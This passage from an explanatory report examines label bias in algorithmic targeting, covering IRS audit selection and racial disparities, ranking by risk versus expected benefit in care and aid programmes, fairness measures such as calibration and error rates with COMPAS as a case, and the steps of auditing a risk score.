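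The largest sums of unpaid tax, by contrast, come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit. Credits have a maximum value but hidden income does not, so these people rank highest when the target is total unpaid tax. They are disproportionately not Black. Among Black claimants, 0.05% are in the top 1% of business-income underreporters, compared with 0.21% of other claimants.

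The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, so the evidence that its choice of target drives the gap is partly indirect. It depends on public descriptions of the Dependent Database and on how closely the simulated credit model matches the real audit rates. This evidence is fairly strong, but the target does not explain the whole gap. A perfect model of overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, while the actual gap is 1.96. Prediction errors may explain some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check family relationships are more likely to lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black.

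### What a switch would cost

Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in examiners' time, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the IRS switched its target to total unpaid tax and kept the number of audits the same, the share of audits involving claimants with such income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average cost per audit would rise from about $33 to about $345. With the realistic models, the average tax found would rise by about $4,200, far more than the extra cost of about $310. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that reducing the racial gap need not conflict with finding unpaid tax efficiently.

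That is a good argument for giving the IRS more money for these audits. If the budget is fixed, however, the same figures favor the credit target. Each dollar spent on examiners' time finds about $178 of unpaid tax under that target and $29 under the other, with which the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many audits. It would probably keep the most lucrative ones, but that is unlikely to make up the whole difference. The researchers accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants in the short term, and suggest it could cut costs by checking more business deductions by mail.

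If the IRS avoided expensive audits, taxpayers could protect themselves by being difficult to audit, which is a reason not to choose audits by cost alone.

### A question that data cannot settle

The random audits show how each target would affect revenue, costs and the audit rates of Black and other taxpayers. They cannot show whether a dollar of wrongly paid credit is worse than a dollar of hidden income, or how much extra revenue would justify a wider racial gap. Those judgments depend on what audits are for, which someone has to decide. Possible aims include finding money, deterring cheating, leaving honest taxpayers alone and spreading audits fairly across income levels.

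Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits. The high audit rate for claimants goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. There is still a serious case for checking credits. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The case for the other target is that the government loses the same amount whether someone overclaims $1,000 in credits or hides income to avoid $1,000 in tax.

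IRS officials say that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Nearly everyone could agree with that principle, but it does not determine which target to choose, because two people can owe the same amount of unpaid tax while only one of them has overclaimed a credit.

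### What the IRS changed

In a September 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the IRS (2023) wrote that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live and was piloting two other ways to select claimants. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) reports that the IRS used to take a fixed number of cases from one stream of returns, even though early and late filers differ, and now takes whichever cases look most productive.

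TIGTA found that the division responsible did cut its audits of claimants, from 183,607 started in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. A cut like this helps claimants who avoid an audit, but it does not by itself make selection more equal. If the IRS had cut the 2014 audits by the same proportion without changing how it selected people, the audit rate would have fallen from 3.00% to about 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to about 0.49% for other claimants. The gap in percentage points would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been almost three times as likely to face an audit.

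The pilots matter more for the choice of target. One tests a machine-learning model that would replace the existing rules but would still look for people who claim credits they don't qualify for. The other, conducted by mail, looks for wrongly claimed business expenses, which is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues recommended. The IRS expected the first results from the business pilot in June 2025 and promised to publish the findings of both, but it does not appear to have published them. In May 2025, TIGTA reported that the IRS still had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to define measures and to check the demographics of its audits every year.

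The IRS also tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the IRS counts an audit as a success if the taxpayer simply doesn't reply. The IRS's own research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, so the no-change rate is a biased proxy for whether audits find real errors. The IRS uses past results to plan new audits, and an earlier version of the tax study, by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), found that selecting audits to minimise this rate tends to increase audits of Black taxpayers. GAO recommended calculating the rate without audits where the taxpayer didn't reply. The IRS agreed, but this and five other recommendations were still open in January 2025.

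Since then, the IRS has become less able to afford expensive audits. It lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported in September 2026 that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the two ends of the income scale.

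## Predicted need and expected benefit

A care programme that measures need perfectly can still choose the wrong patients. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A comatose patient on a ventilator is extremely ill and will have very high medical costs, but a care programme can do little for that patient yet. Someone who has just started taking insulin may be much less ill, but a few well-timed phone calls could prevent a serious complication. Ideally, a programme would therefore also select patients by how much it can help them, which is much harder to measure than need.

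### Treatment effects

Each person has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it. The *treatment effect* is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody observes the treatment effect for a single person. If a patient joins the programme and stays out of hospital, her records contain Y(1), her outcome with the programme, but she might have stayed out of hospital anyway. As Guerdan and colleagues point out, the data contain an outcome only for the action someone chose. An analyst therefore can't train a model on treatment effects the way an insurer trains one on costs.

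What an analyst can estimate is the average effect among people with the same inputs:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

The most reliable way to estimate the effect of help is a randomised trial. The trial assigns help at random, so among people with similar inputs, those who got it are comparable to those who didn't. The difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect. A risk score estimates only E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome for people with inputs X if nobody helps them.

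In an invented example, a programme has 100 places for 300 patients, and a model predicts each patient's risk of going into hospital perfectly.

| Patients | Risk without the programme | Risk with the programme | Admissions prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at very high risk | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| 100 at high risk | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| 100 at moderate risk | 20% | 15% | 5 |

The programme prevents 4 admissions if it ranks patients by risk, about 10 on average if it chooses them by lottery, and 20 if it ranks them by expected benefit. But if the programme cut everyone's risk by a quarter, the patients at highest risk would gain most and ranking by risk would be ideal. Only evidence about the particular programme can show which case is closer to the truth.

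### The Camden trial

The best-known test of helping the neediest patients took place in Camden, New Jersey. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers used daily hospital data to find people with complex problems and frequent hospital stays, who accounted for less than 0.5% of the city's population but 11% of its hospital spending. After they left hospital, nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home, went with them to medical appointments, and helped them with medicines and benefits. The programme became famous, and federal money helped spread it to other cities.

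Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted to hospital. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the readmission rate was 0.82 percentage points higher in the programme group (95% confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61).

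The programme's patients were 38 percentage points less likely to go into hospital in the six months after they enrolled than in the six months before, but admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group. Without that group, the programme would have looked very successful. This is *regression to the mean*. Patients enter such a programme during an unusually bad period, and on average the next period is better whether or not anyone helps them. *Digital health tools and point solutions* gives the example of people who join a heart programme after a heart attack. Their costs would fall the next year anyway, because they have already had the heart attack and the operation that followed.

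Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean is also a problem for choosing patients. Many people with very high costs today won't have them for long, and when costs do stay high, preventable hospital stays may account for little of the total. A model that predicts next year's costs can learn which patients tend to recover on their own, which can help with the first problem but not the second.

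The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and because all the patients were frequent users of hospitals, it can't show whether less ill people would have gained more. Trials of similar programmes for patients with simpler needs have found 15% to 45% fewer readmissions, but those programmes also differed in other ways. The Camden staff often couldn't reach people as quickly as planned, partly because some patients had no stable home or telephone. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same trial by a team that included Coalition staff, found fewer readmissions after 30 and 90 days among patients who took part more. The programme may therefore work for some people, although a secondary analysis is weaker evidence than the trial's main comparison.

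### Ranking by risk against ranking by benefit

Students in the United States have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used an experiment in New York that randomly assigned community college students to get extra reminders by text and email. Among the 25,167 students in the 2017 experiment, the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%.

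The researchers then asked what would have happened if the colleges had been able to remind only half of the students. Because reminders were assigned at random, they could take the students that a rule for choosing that half would have picked and compare those who got reminders with those who didn't. They tested each rule on students whose data they hadn't used to build it.

| Which half of the students get reminders | Share of the full gain |
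|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply on their own | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated directly | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated from their chance of applying | 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most worked less well than reminding students chosen at random. A reminder is a weak form of help, and it probably worked best on students who were already close to applying.

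The most successful rule used a simple model in which a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor is 1.35, a 50% chance of applying rises to 57%, while a 5% chance rises only to 6.6% and a 95% chance to 96.2%. The rule therefore sends reminders to students whose chance of applying is near 50%. It beat the more flexible method because individual effects are hard to estimate, even with thousands of students, whereas the chance of applying without a reminder is fairly easy to predict.

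One experiment with reminders isn't enough to show that ranking by risk is usually a mistake. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared ranking by risk with ranking by estimated effect, using data from five randomised trials. These tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. Ranking by estimated effect did significantly better than ranking by risk only in the trial of school classes. In the trials of grants and sore throats, ranking by risk did at least as well.

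Sharma and Wilder then gave their model part of the outcome data in advance, to imitate a much more accurate model. Ranking by effect did clearly better in all five trials, and usually still did better when they biased the estimates by deleting selected records. A model in real use would not have this outcome data, so the exercise shows how much could be gained from better estimates, not what an organisation could achieve with the data it has.

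In other cases, risk did not predict benefit well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a model that predicted the length of people's unemployment more accurately than earlier models did, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the help on offer.

Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, reviews an Oregon experiment in which Medicaid had shown no clear effect on blood pressure overall. A later analysis found an improvement in one group, people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care. A score that predicts cost would probably rank these people near the bottom. Depression improved most among older people with extensive health problems, so the best people to help depended on which outcome mattered.

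Sheth and colleagues ran the most direct recent test in care management, following 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State in 2024. All were in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics kept ranking these patients by risk, while the other switched to ranking them by how much a model predicted the programme would reduce their visits. Only 20.4% of patients in the top third of one ranking were also in the top third of the other. Over the following months, the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected, a fall of about half.

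That is a very large effect for a change in the order of a list, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Managers chose which clinics would switch, and four of the five authors work for the company that runs the programme. The patients who took part, about 31% of the total, had 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months, which would account for only about 64 of the overall reduction of 92.4. The rest could be due to chance or to other differences between the clinics. The small overlap between the two lists is better established, and it means that the choice of target greatly affects who gets help.

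### Should help go to the neediest?

The main argument for targeting benefit is that it does more good in total. That total can give more weight to poorer people's gains. Suppose one household lives on $100 a month and would gain $20 from a grant, while another lives on $200 and would gain $30. If we compare gains as a percentage of income, the poorer household comes first, with 20% against 15%. But if the richer household would gain $50 instead, or 25%, it comes first despite being less needy.

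In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) compared targeting by need with targeting by expected benefit, using data on 4,749 households eligible for a cash programme in rural Kenya. They used machine learning to predict which half would be poorest without the money and which half would gain most from it. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most, but the effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half that gained most. In the version published in 2025, they concluded that choosing households by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". Sharma and Wilder similarly found that, where ranking by effect worked at all, a policymaker would usually have to value gains to people at high risk about 4.5 times as much as gains to people at low risk to prefer ranking by risk.

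Those who favour need can reply that people have a claim to help because they are badly off, even if they would gain less from it. Sharma and Wilder accept that their comparison leaves this view out, since they judge a policy only by its outcomes. A low expected benefit can also result from earlier disadvantage. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that the poorest households sometimes lack the skills or circumstances to make full use of assistance, and that this may be part of why they are poor. A programme that ranks people by expected benefit would then pass over these households for the same reasons that they need help.

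There is also a practical reason to use predicted need. An organisation can often predict need from the records it already has, but it usually has to run an experiment to estimate benefit well, and the five trials suggest that even an experiment may not be enough.

The strength of these arguments depends on what the programme is for. If the aim is to prevent hospital admissions, the case for ranking by expected benefit is strong. In the invented example, ranking by risk would lead to 16 more admissions because help would go to very ill people for whom it rarely changes anything. The case for ranking by need is stronger when the help is something people should have anyway, such as food or housing. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) notes that programmes in social housing, poverty relief and unemployment support often explicitly aim to reach the worst-off people.

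An organisation can also avoid some of the conflict between need and benefit. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to those who gain most from it while working to remove the barriers that hold back the poorest. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (2026) recommends recording a patient's need separately from the recommended help and from the decision whether to provide it now, so that nobody mistakes a low priority for low need. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2024) shows how to design lotteries that favour people in greater need, so that an organisation can learn about effects without ignoring need.

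### When estimated benefit is biased

Ranking by benefit does not get rid of label bias. If the label Y is the ideal target T plus an error e, as before, then the measured effect is:

Y(1) − Y(0) = [T(1) − T(0)] + [e(1) − e(0)]

If the error is the same with and without the programme, it cancels out. Otherwise it distorts the estimated effect, even in a perfectly run randomised trial.

In the earlier example with two groups, a year's care cost $1,000 per unit of need in group A and $700 in group B. If a programme reduces a person's need from 6 to 5, costs fall by $1,000 in group A but only $700 in group B, so the same improvement looks smaller in B. If the programme also helps people in B get the care they had been missing, so that their care costs as much per unit of need as it does in A, the cost for this person in B rises from $4,200 to $5,000. A model trained to find savings would then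 predict higher costs for people in B and rank them last, although their health improved just as much.

Differences in uptake can also make a programme seem less effective for one group than it is. Suppose a programme prevents 20 admissions per 100 participants in both groups, but 60% of people in A accept an offer and only 30% in B do, perhaps because appointments clash with work. Each 100 offers then prevent 12 admissions in A and 6 in B. These figures are correct for offers made in the same way, but participants in both groups benefit equally. A model trained on past offers would send more of the places to A, even though evening appointments might close the gap.

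Sheth and colleagues trained their model on earlier differences between patients who did and didn't take part, so it could have this fault. They found no significant difference in results by race. The reduction in visits was 64.7 per 1,000 patient-months for Black patients and 106.1 for white patients, but the margins of error were wide, so there could still be a considerable gap.

Health outcomes other than cost can have similar problems. Some models for lung cancer screening predict how many years of life a scan would save. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) reports the concern that these models may understate the benefit to Black patients. Black Americans have a lower life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so catching a cancer early appears to save fewer years.

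Some errors come from the model rather than the label. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show that a model trained on randomised data can predict effects well overall and still be systematically wrong for particular groups. Adding group membership as an input, or collecting more data, doesn't necessarily fix this. An analyst can check for it by comparing the average predicted effect in each group with the actual difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people in that group. Subtracting the full gap between these two figures from the predictions tends to overcorrect in small groups, where the gap may be mostly noise, so Persson and colleagues apply only part of the correction. However, the check uses whatever outcome the trial recorded, so the model that ranked group B last because treating it raised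 costs could still pass.

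## Fairness measures when the label is a proxy

Most tests for group bias, like the check on predicted benefits, compare a model's scores or decisions with a recorded outcome, so any bias in that record also affects the test.

Suppose a programme either selects someone (D = 1) or doesn't (D = 0), and that person either has the outcome of interest (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). R is the person's score. Analysts calculate these measures in each group and compare the results:

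- *Selection rate*: the share of the group that the programme selects, P(D = 1).
- Sensitivity: the share of people with the outcome whom the programme selects, P(D = 1 | Y = 1).
- *False positive rate*: the share of people without the outcome whom the programme selects anyway, P(D = 1 | Y = 0).
- *Positive predictive value*: the share of selected people who have the outcome, P(Y = 1 | D = 1).
- Calibration by group: at every score r, the average outcome E[Y | R = r] is the same in each group.

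Only the selection rate is calculated without Y, the recorded outcome. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that popular measures such as calibration and the false positive rate rely on the assumption that Y accurately represents what an organisation wants to predict. Researchers often admit that it might not, but rarely measure how much the two differ.

### One programme, two outcomes

In the earlier example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people and the same distribution of needs, but a year's care costs $1,000 per unit of need in A and $700 in B. The insurer predicts cost perfectly and admits everyone whose predicted cost is $6,000 or more. The table compares its decisions with two outcomes, first a cost of $6,000 or more and then a need of 8 or more.

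| Measure | Cost, group A | Cost, group B | Need, group A | Need, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 300 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Average among those selected | $7,333 | $7,000 | 7.3 | 10 |

The model makes no errors in either group when measured against cost, but the programme reaches everyone in A with a need of 8 or more and only a third of such people in B. The scores are also miscalibrated for need, because a score of $6,000 in A corresponds to a need of 6, while a lower score of $5,600 in B corresponds to a need of 8.

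The higher false positive rate in A is an advantage for that group, because 150 people got help ahead of others who needed it more. If selection led to a tax audit, the same rate would be an unfair burden on A.

An auditor with no data on need would see only one sign of trouble, the selection rates of 30% and 5%. Every bill, score and decision would be the same if care cost $1,000 per unit of need in both groups and people in B were healthier, with needs of 1.4, 2.8, 4.2, 5.6 and 7. In that case, the gap would be justified. The auditor cannot distinguish these two situations using the cost data alone.

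When Ceccon and colleagues biased the training labels in real datasets, the models' sensitivity for the disadvantaged group fell in every dataset. They could detect the drop only because they had left the test labels intact.

Biased labels can also create an apparent gap. *False Confidence* (2026) compared one model's outlines of neck vertebrae in 76 medical images with experts' outlines, then with another model's. None of 63 tests found a significant difference between groups when the experts' outlines were the reference, but 11 did when the other model's were, all between age groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the opposite effect. When researchers increased label corruption in one dataset from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap measured with those labels narrowed from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

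### The impossibility result

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no recorded reoffence, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The tool's developer replied, correctly, that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

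Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this could happen. Let p be the share of a group that has the outcome and PPV the positive predictive value. Then:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a share p of a group has the positive label, the tool correctly selects p × sensitivity of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it selects wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p, the share without the label, gives the false positive rate.

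In Chouldechova's data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool had a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 60% in both groups, its false positive rate would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. To make those rates equal, its developer would have to let sensitivity or positive predictive value differ between the groups.

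Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: scores match the actual frequency of the outcome in each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people without the outcome also have the same average score in both groups. Scores can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Even meeting them approximately requires the data to be close to one of those cases.

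Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that risk scores can be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates across groups. Staff can sometimes achieve this by using a different cut-off for each group.

Both proofs apply to any outcome an analyst uses, even the wrong one. In the example, high cost is much more common in A than in B, but the model passes every test against cost because it predicts cost perfectly. If it predicted cost less well, the measures would conflict, and an analyst might blame the conflict on a difference between the groups that exists only in their costs. High need is equally common in both groups, at 15%, so a better score could meet all the conditions for need without contradicting the proofs.

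### How small an error would change the finding?

COMPAS has this problem because the records identify only the reoffenders who got caught. Chouldechova noted that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, and that fairness findings could be misleading if offenders in some groups are more likely to be caught than those in others.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how much unrecorded reoffending would reverse such a finding. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*, which is unrelated to sensitivity as a fairness measure. To simplify the mathematics, the researchers assumed that every recorded reoffence was real and that the records for Black defendants were complete. They then varied α, the share of white defendants who reoffended without getting caught.

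For example, take 1,000 white defendants with the same rates as in the COMPAS data. About 390 have a recorded reoffence, and 203 of those had a high-risk score, so the recorded sensitivity is 52%. Now suppose that another 120 reoffended without getting caught, which would make the true rate equal to the recorded rate for Black defendants. If all 120 had low scores, the tool identified 203 of 510 reoffenders, or 40%. If all 120 had high scores, it identified 323 of 510, or 63%. In general, if t is the share of white defendants who had both a recorded reoffence and a high score, and p is the share with a recorded reoffence:

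t/(p + α) ≤ true sensitivity ≤ (t + α)/(p + α)

When Fogliato and colleagues assumed that the true reoffending rates were equal across racial groups, most ways of dividing the unrecorded reoffenders between high and low scores made the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates larger than in the recorded data. This counts against the argument, made by some people, that the gaps were just a by-product of different reoffending rates.

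The finding that COMPAS was calibrated was also fragile. In one test, it could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, depending on their scores, and at 7% it could fail whatever their scores. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough if they all had a score of 8. That number rose to 30 when the researchers assumed that at most about a tenth of reoffenders at any score were hidden.

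Undetected reoffending could also account for an apparent bias. Using sentencing records from Pennsylvania, the team built a tool that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. The bias could disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without getting caught. They would make up 6.9% of all the white offenders who reoffended.

These results show what could happen but don't establish how likely it is. Hidden reoffending must be common, since police leave so many crimes unsolved, but the results depend on how much more common it is in one group than in the other. The earlier arrest data suggest that this difference is large for drug crimes and small for serious violence. Calibration for arrests of any kind is therefore weak evidence of calibration for reoffending, but calibration for violent arrests is better evidence.

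Extra assumptions can narrow the range of possible results. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) show in *The Fragility of Fairness* that the recorded sensitivity equals the true sensitivity if every reoffender in a group has the same chance of getting caught, because the recorded reoffenders are then a random sample of all reoffenders in that group. That assumption is hard to believe when police patrol some neighbourhoods much more than others. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that analysts can see which ones the result depends on.

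They also built software for this kind of analysis and used it on 14 standard fairness datasets. Comparisons of selection rates were the most robust to errors in the data, and comparisons of positive predictive value were the least robust. In one dataset, 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people were enough, in the worst case, to allow the largest possible gap in error rates. Selection rates are robust to wrong labels because they are calculated without labels, but for the same reason they cannot show whether a gap is justified.

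### Predicting a diagnosis instead of a disease

Sometimes researchers can compare the proxy with a better measure of the outcome. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used a US health survey of about 18,000 adults that included a blood test and recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes. They trained a model to predict the diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity.

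They then compared the model's scores with a fuller outcome that counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a blood test showing diabetes. The scores were too low for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. A likely reason is that these groups have less access to doctors, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated for diagnoses and still lead doctors to test too few people, particularly in these groups.

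Training on the fuller outcome did not guarantee calibration either. When the researchers left race and ethnicity out of the model's inputs, an estimated risk of 1% corresponded to an actual rate of about 0.5% for white people and 1.6% for Asian people. A failed calibration check against a good reference outcome therefore shows a fault, but an analyst still has to find out whether it is in the label or the inputs.

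### Should organisations enforce equal rates?

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that using different cut-offs for different groups to eliminate a gap can harm people in every group. Earlier research suggests that a diabetes test is worth the cost and inconvenience for people whose risk is above 1.5%. With that cut-off, doctors would test 76% of white people, 88% of Black people, 90% of Hispanic people and 93% of Asian people.

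Testing 85% of each group instead would mean lowering the cut-off to about 1% for white people and raising it to about 2.5% for Asian people. Some white people would then have tests that weren't worth having, and some Asian people would miss tests that would probably have helped them. Making sensitivity equal would cause the same problem, with cut-offs of 0.9% for white people and 2.5% for Asian people.

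Lung cancer screening is similar. Coots and colleagues calculated that, with the recommended cut-off of 2%, screening would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer and 10% of Black people with it, the lowest share of any group. To miss about 15% in every group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off for Black people to 2.3%.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain that error rates differ between groups even when every score is accurate, because some groups have more people far above the cut-off. They recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risk alike. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues show that enforcing some popular definitions of fairness could leave colleges with a student body that is both less diverse and less academically prepared.

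These arguments depend on scores that measure the right thing. If the insurer in the example had to select equal shares of both groups, each group would get 175 of the 350 places. The programme would then reach all 300 people with a need of 8 or more, instead of 200, even though the insurer still ranked people by cost. The rule works here because the two groups have the same needs and cost ranks people correctly within each group. If people in B were healthier, the same rule would take 125 places from people in A with a need of 6 and give them to people in B with needs of 5.6 or 4.2.

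*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that equal selection rates can make sense when the recorded outcomes are biased and there is reason to expect the true rates to be equal. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines how fairness constraints in training can help a model overcome biased labels. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to more kinds of data, under certain conditions.

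Another reply is that unequal error rates can be unfair in themselves. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences. Among people who would not reoffend, the racial gap in average sentences equals the extra sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the earlier rates of 42% and 26%, an extra 12 months would mean sentences that are about two months longer on average for Black defendants in this group. In the COMPAS data, a Black defendant with no recorded reoffence had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk score, even after adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

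Reducing disparities may also lower accuracy very little. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied programmes with limited resources in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, and found that the loss of accuracy was negligible.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that allocating scarce resources involves a choice between maximising the total benefit and dividing it more evenly between groups. They simulated a programme that offered people free rides to court, in a city where Black residents lived further from court and their rides cost more. Giving half of the rides to Black residents led to 710 extra court appearances, compared with 730 under the policy that maximised appearances. Of 144 Americans they surveyed about such a choice, only 19% preferred to maximise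 appearances.

The case against equal selection rates is strong for diabetes tests, because the survey measured the disease well and doctors could test everyone who would benefit. It is much weaker when the label is biased, because a single cut-off on a biased score already treats similar people differently. Even then, choosing equal selection rates means guessing how large the bias is, and measuring need directly is a better remedy for organisations that can do it. Better data would not resolve the disagreement over sentencing, because people also disagree about how to weigh unfair punishment against accurate prediction.

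### Matching the measure to the decision

Calibration against need, especially near the cut-off, is usually the most useful measure for a programme with few places. It shows whether people in one group have to be sicker than people in another to get a place, as Black patients did in the 2019 hospital study.

Calibration alone is not enough. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores applicants' income and credit history and estimates risk only from their neighbourhood. The scores could be calibrated by race, yet the bank could still deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants in high-risk neighbourhoods. Petersen and colleagues therefore recommend also checking how well the scores within each group separate people with the outcome from people without it.

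They also show that accurate scores can produce very lopsided results when places are scarce. If one group generally has higher risks, a high cut-off can give it nearly all the places, even though many people in the other group also have the outcome. They suggest comparing each group's share of the places with its share of the people who have the outcome. In the example, half of the people with a need of 8 or more are in B, but B gets only 14% of the places.

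Sensitivity is more important in emergency triage because missed critical conditions do the most harm. A gap in sensitivity between groups is a reason to investigate, but it can exist even if the scores are accurate, as with lung cancer screening. The next step is to compare patients just below the cut-off. If those in one group are more often critically ill, the scores are probably biased against that group.

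When selection is a burden, as with audits, investigations and detention, the false positive rate measures how often people who have done nothing wrong are selected. To calculate this rate, an agency needs to know the true outcome for people it didn't select as well as for those it did. The IRS can estimate the rate from its random audits, but most agencies have nothing similar.

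## Auditing with missing group data and missing outcomes

To check a score for label bias, an auditor needs each person's score, the group they belong to, and an outcome closer to the ideal target than the training label. Organisations nearly always have the scores, but many don't record race or ethnicity, and most learn the outcome only for the people they selected.

### The steps of an audit

The steps below largely follow the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* by Obermeyer and colleagues, which explains how to audit a score already in use.

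1. Collect the scores that staff used, including those of people the programme turned away, and find out what happened to everyone afterwards.
2. Choose the groups to compare. Besides race and sex, a hospital might compare rural with urban patients, or speakers of different languages.
3. Check that the scores predict the training label equally well in each group. A failure suggests a fault such as too little data on one group, but a pass is no evidence against label bias.
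4. Choose several reference outcomes that matter for the decision.
5. For each of these, draw a plot with the score on the horizontal axis, in bins such as percentiles, and the average outcome in each bin on the vertical axis. Give each group its own line, with error bars.
6. Test the gap between the groups at the cut-off and report its margin of error.

If the lines coincide, the score is calibrated by group for that outcome. If one group's line is higher, its members have to be worse off to get the same score. The *Playbook* suggests comparing everyone above the cut-off, for example the top 2% of scores. Comparing only people with scores close to the cut-off is safer, because one group may have more people far above the cut-off.

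The margin of error matters most for small groups. Suppose that, near the cut-off, 400 patients from group A average 4 chronic conditions and 100 from group B average 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups. The gap is 1 condition, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.5. With only 10 patients from group B, the interval would run from −0.6 to 2.6, and the auditor should report that the audit was too small to tell whether there is bias, rather than that it found none.

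### Why one reference outcome is not enough

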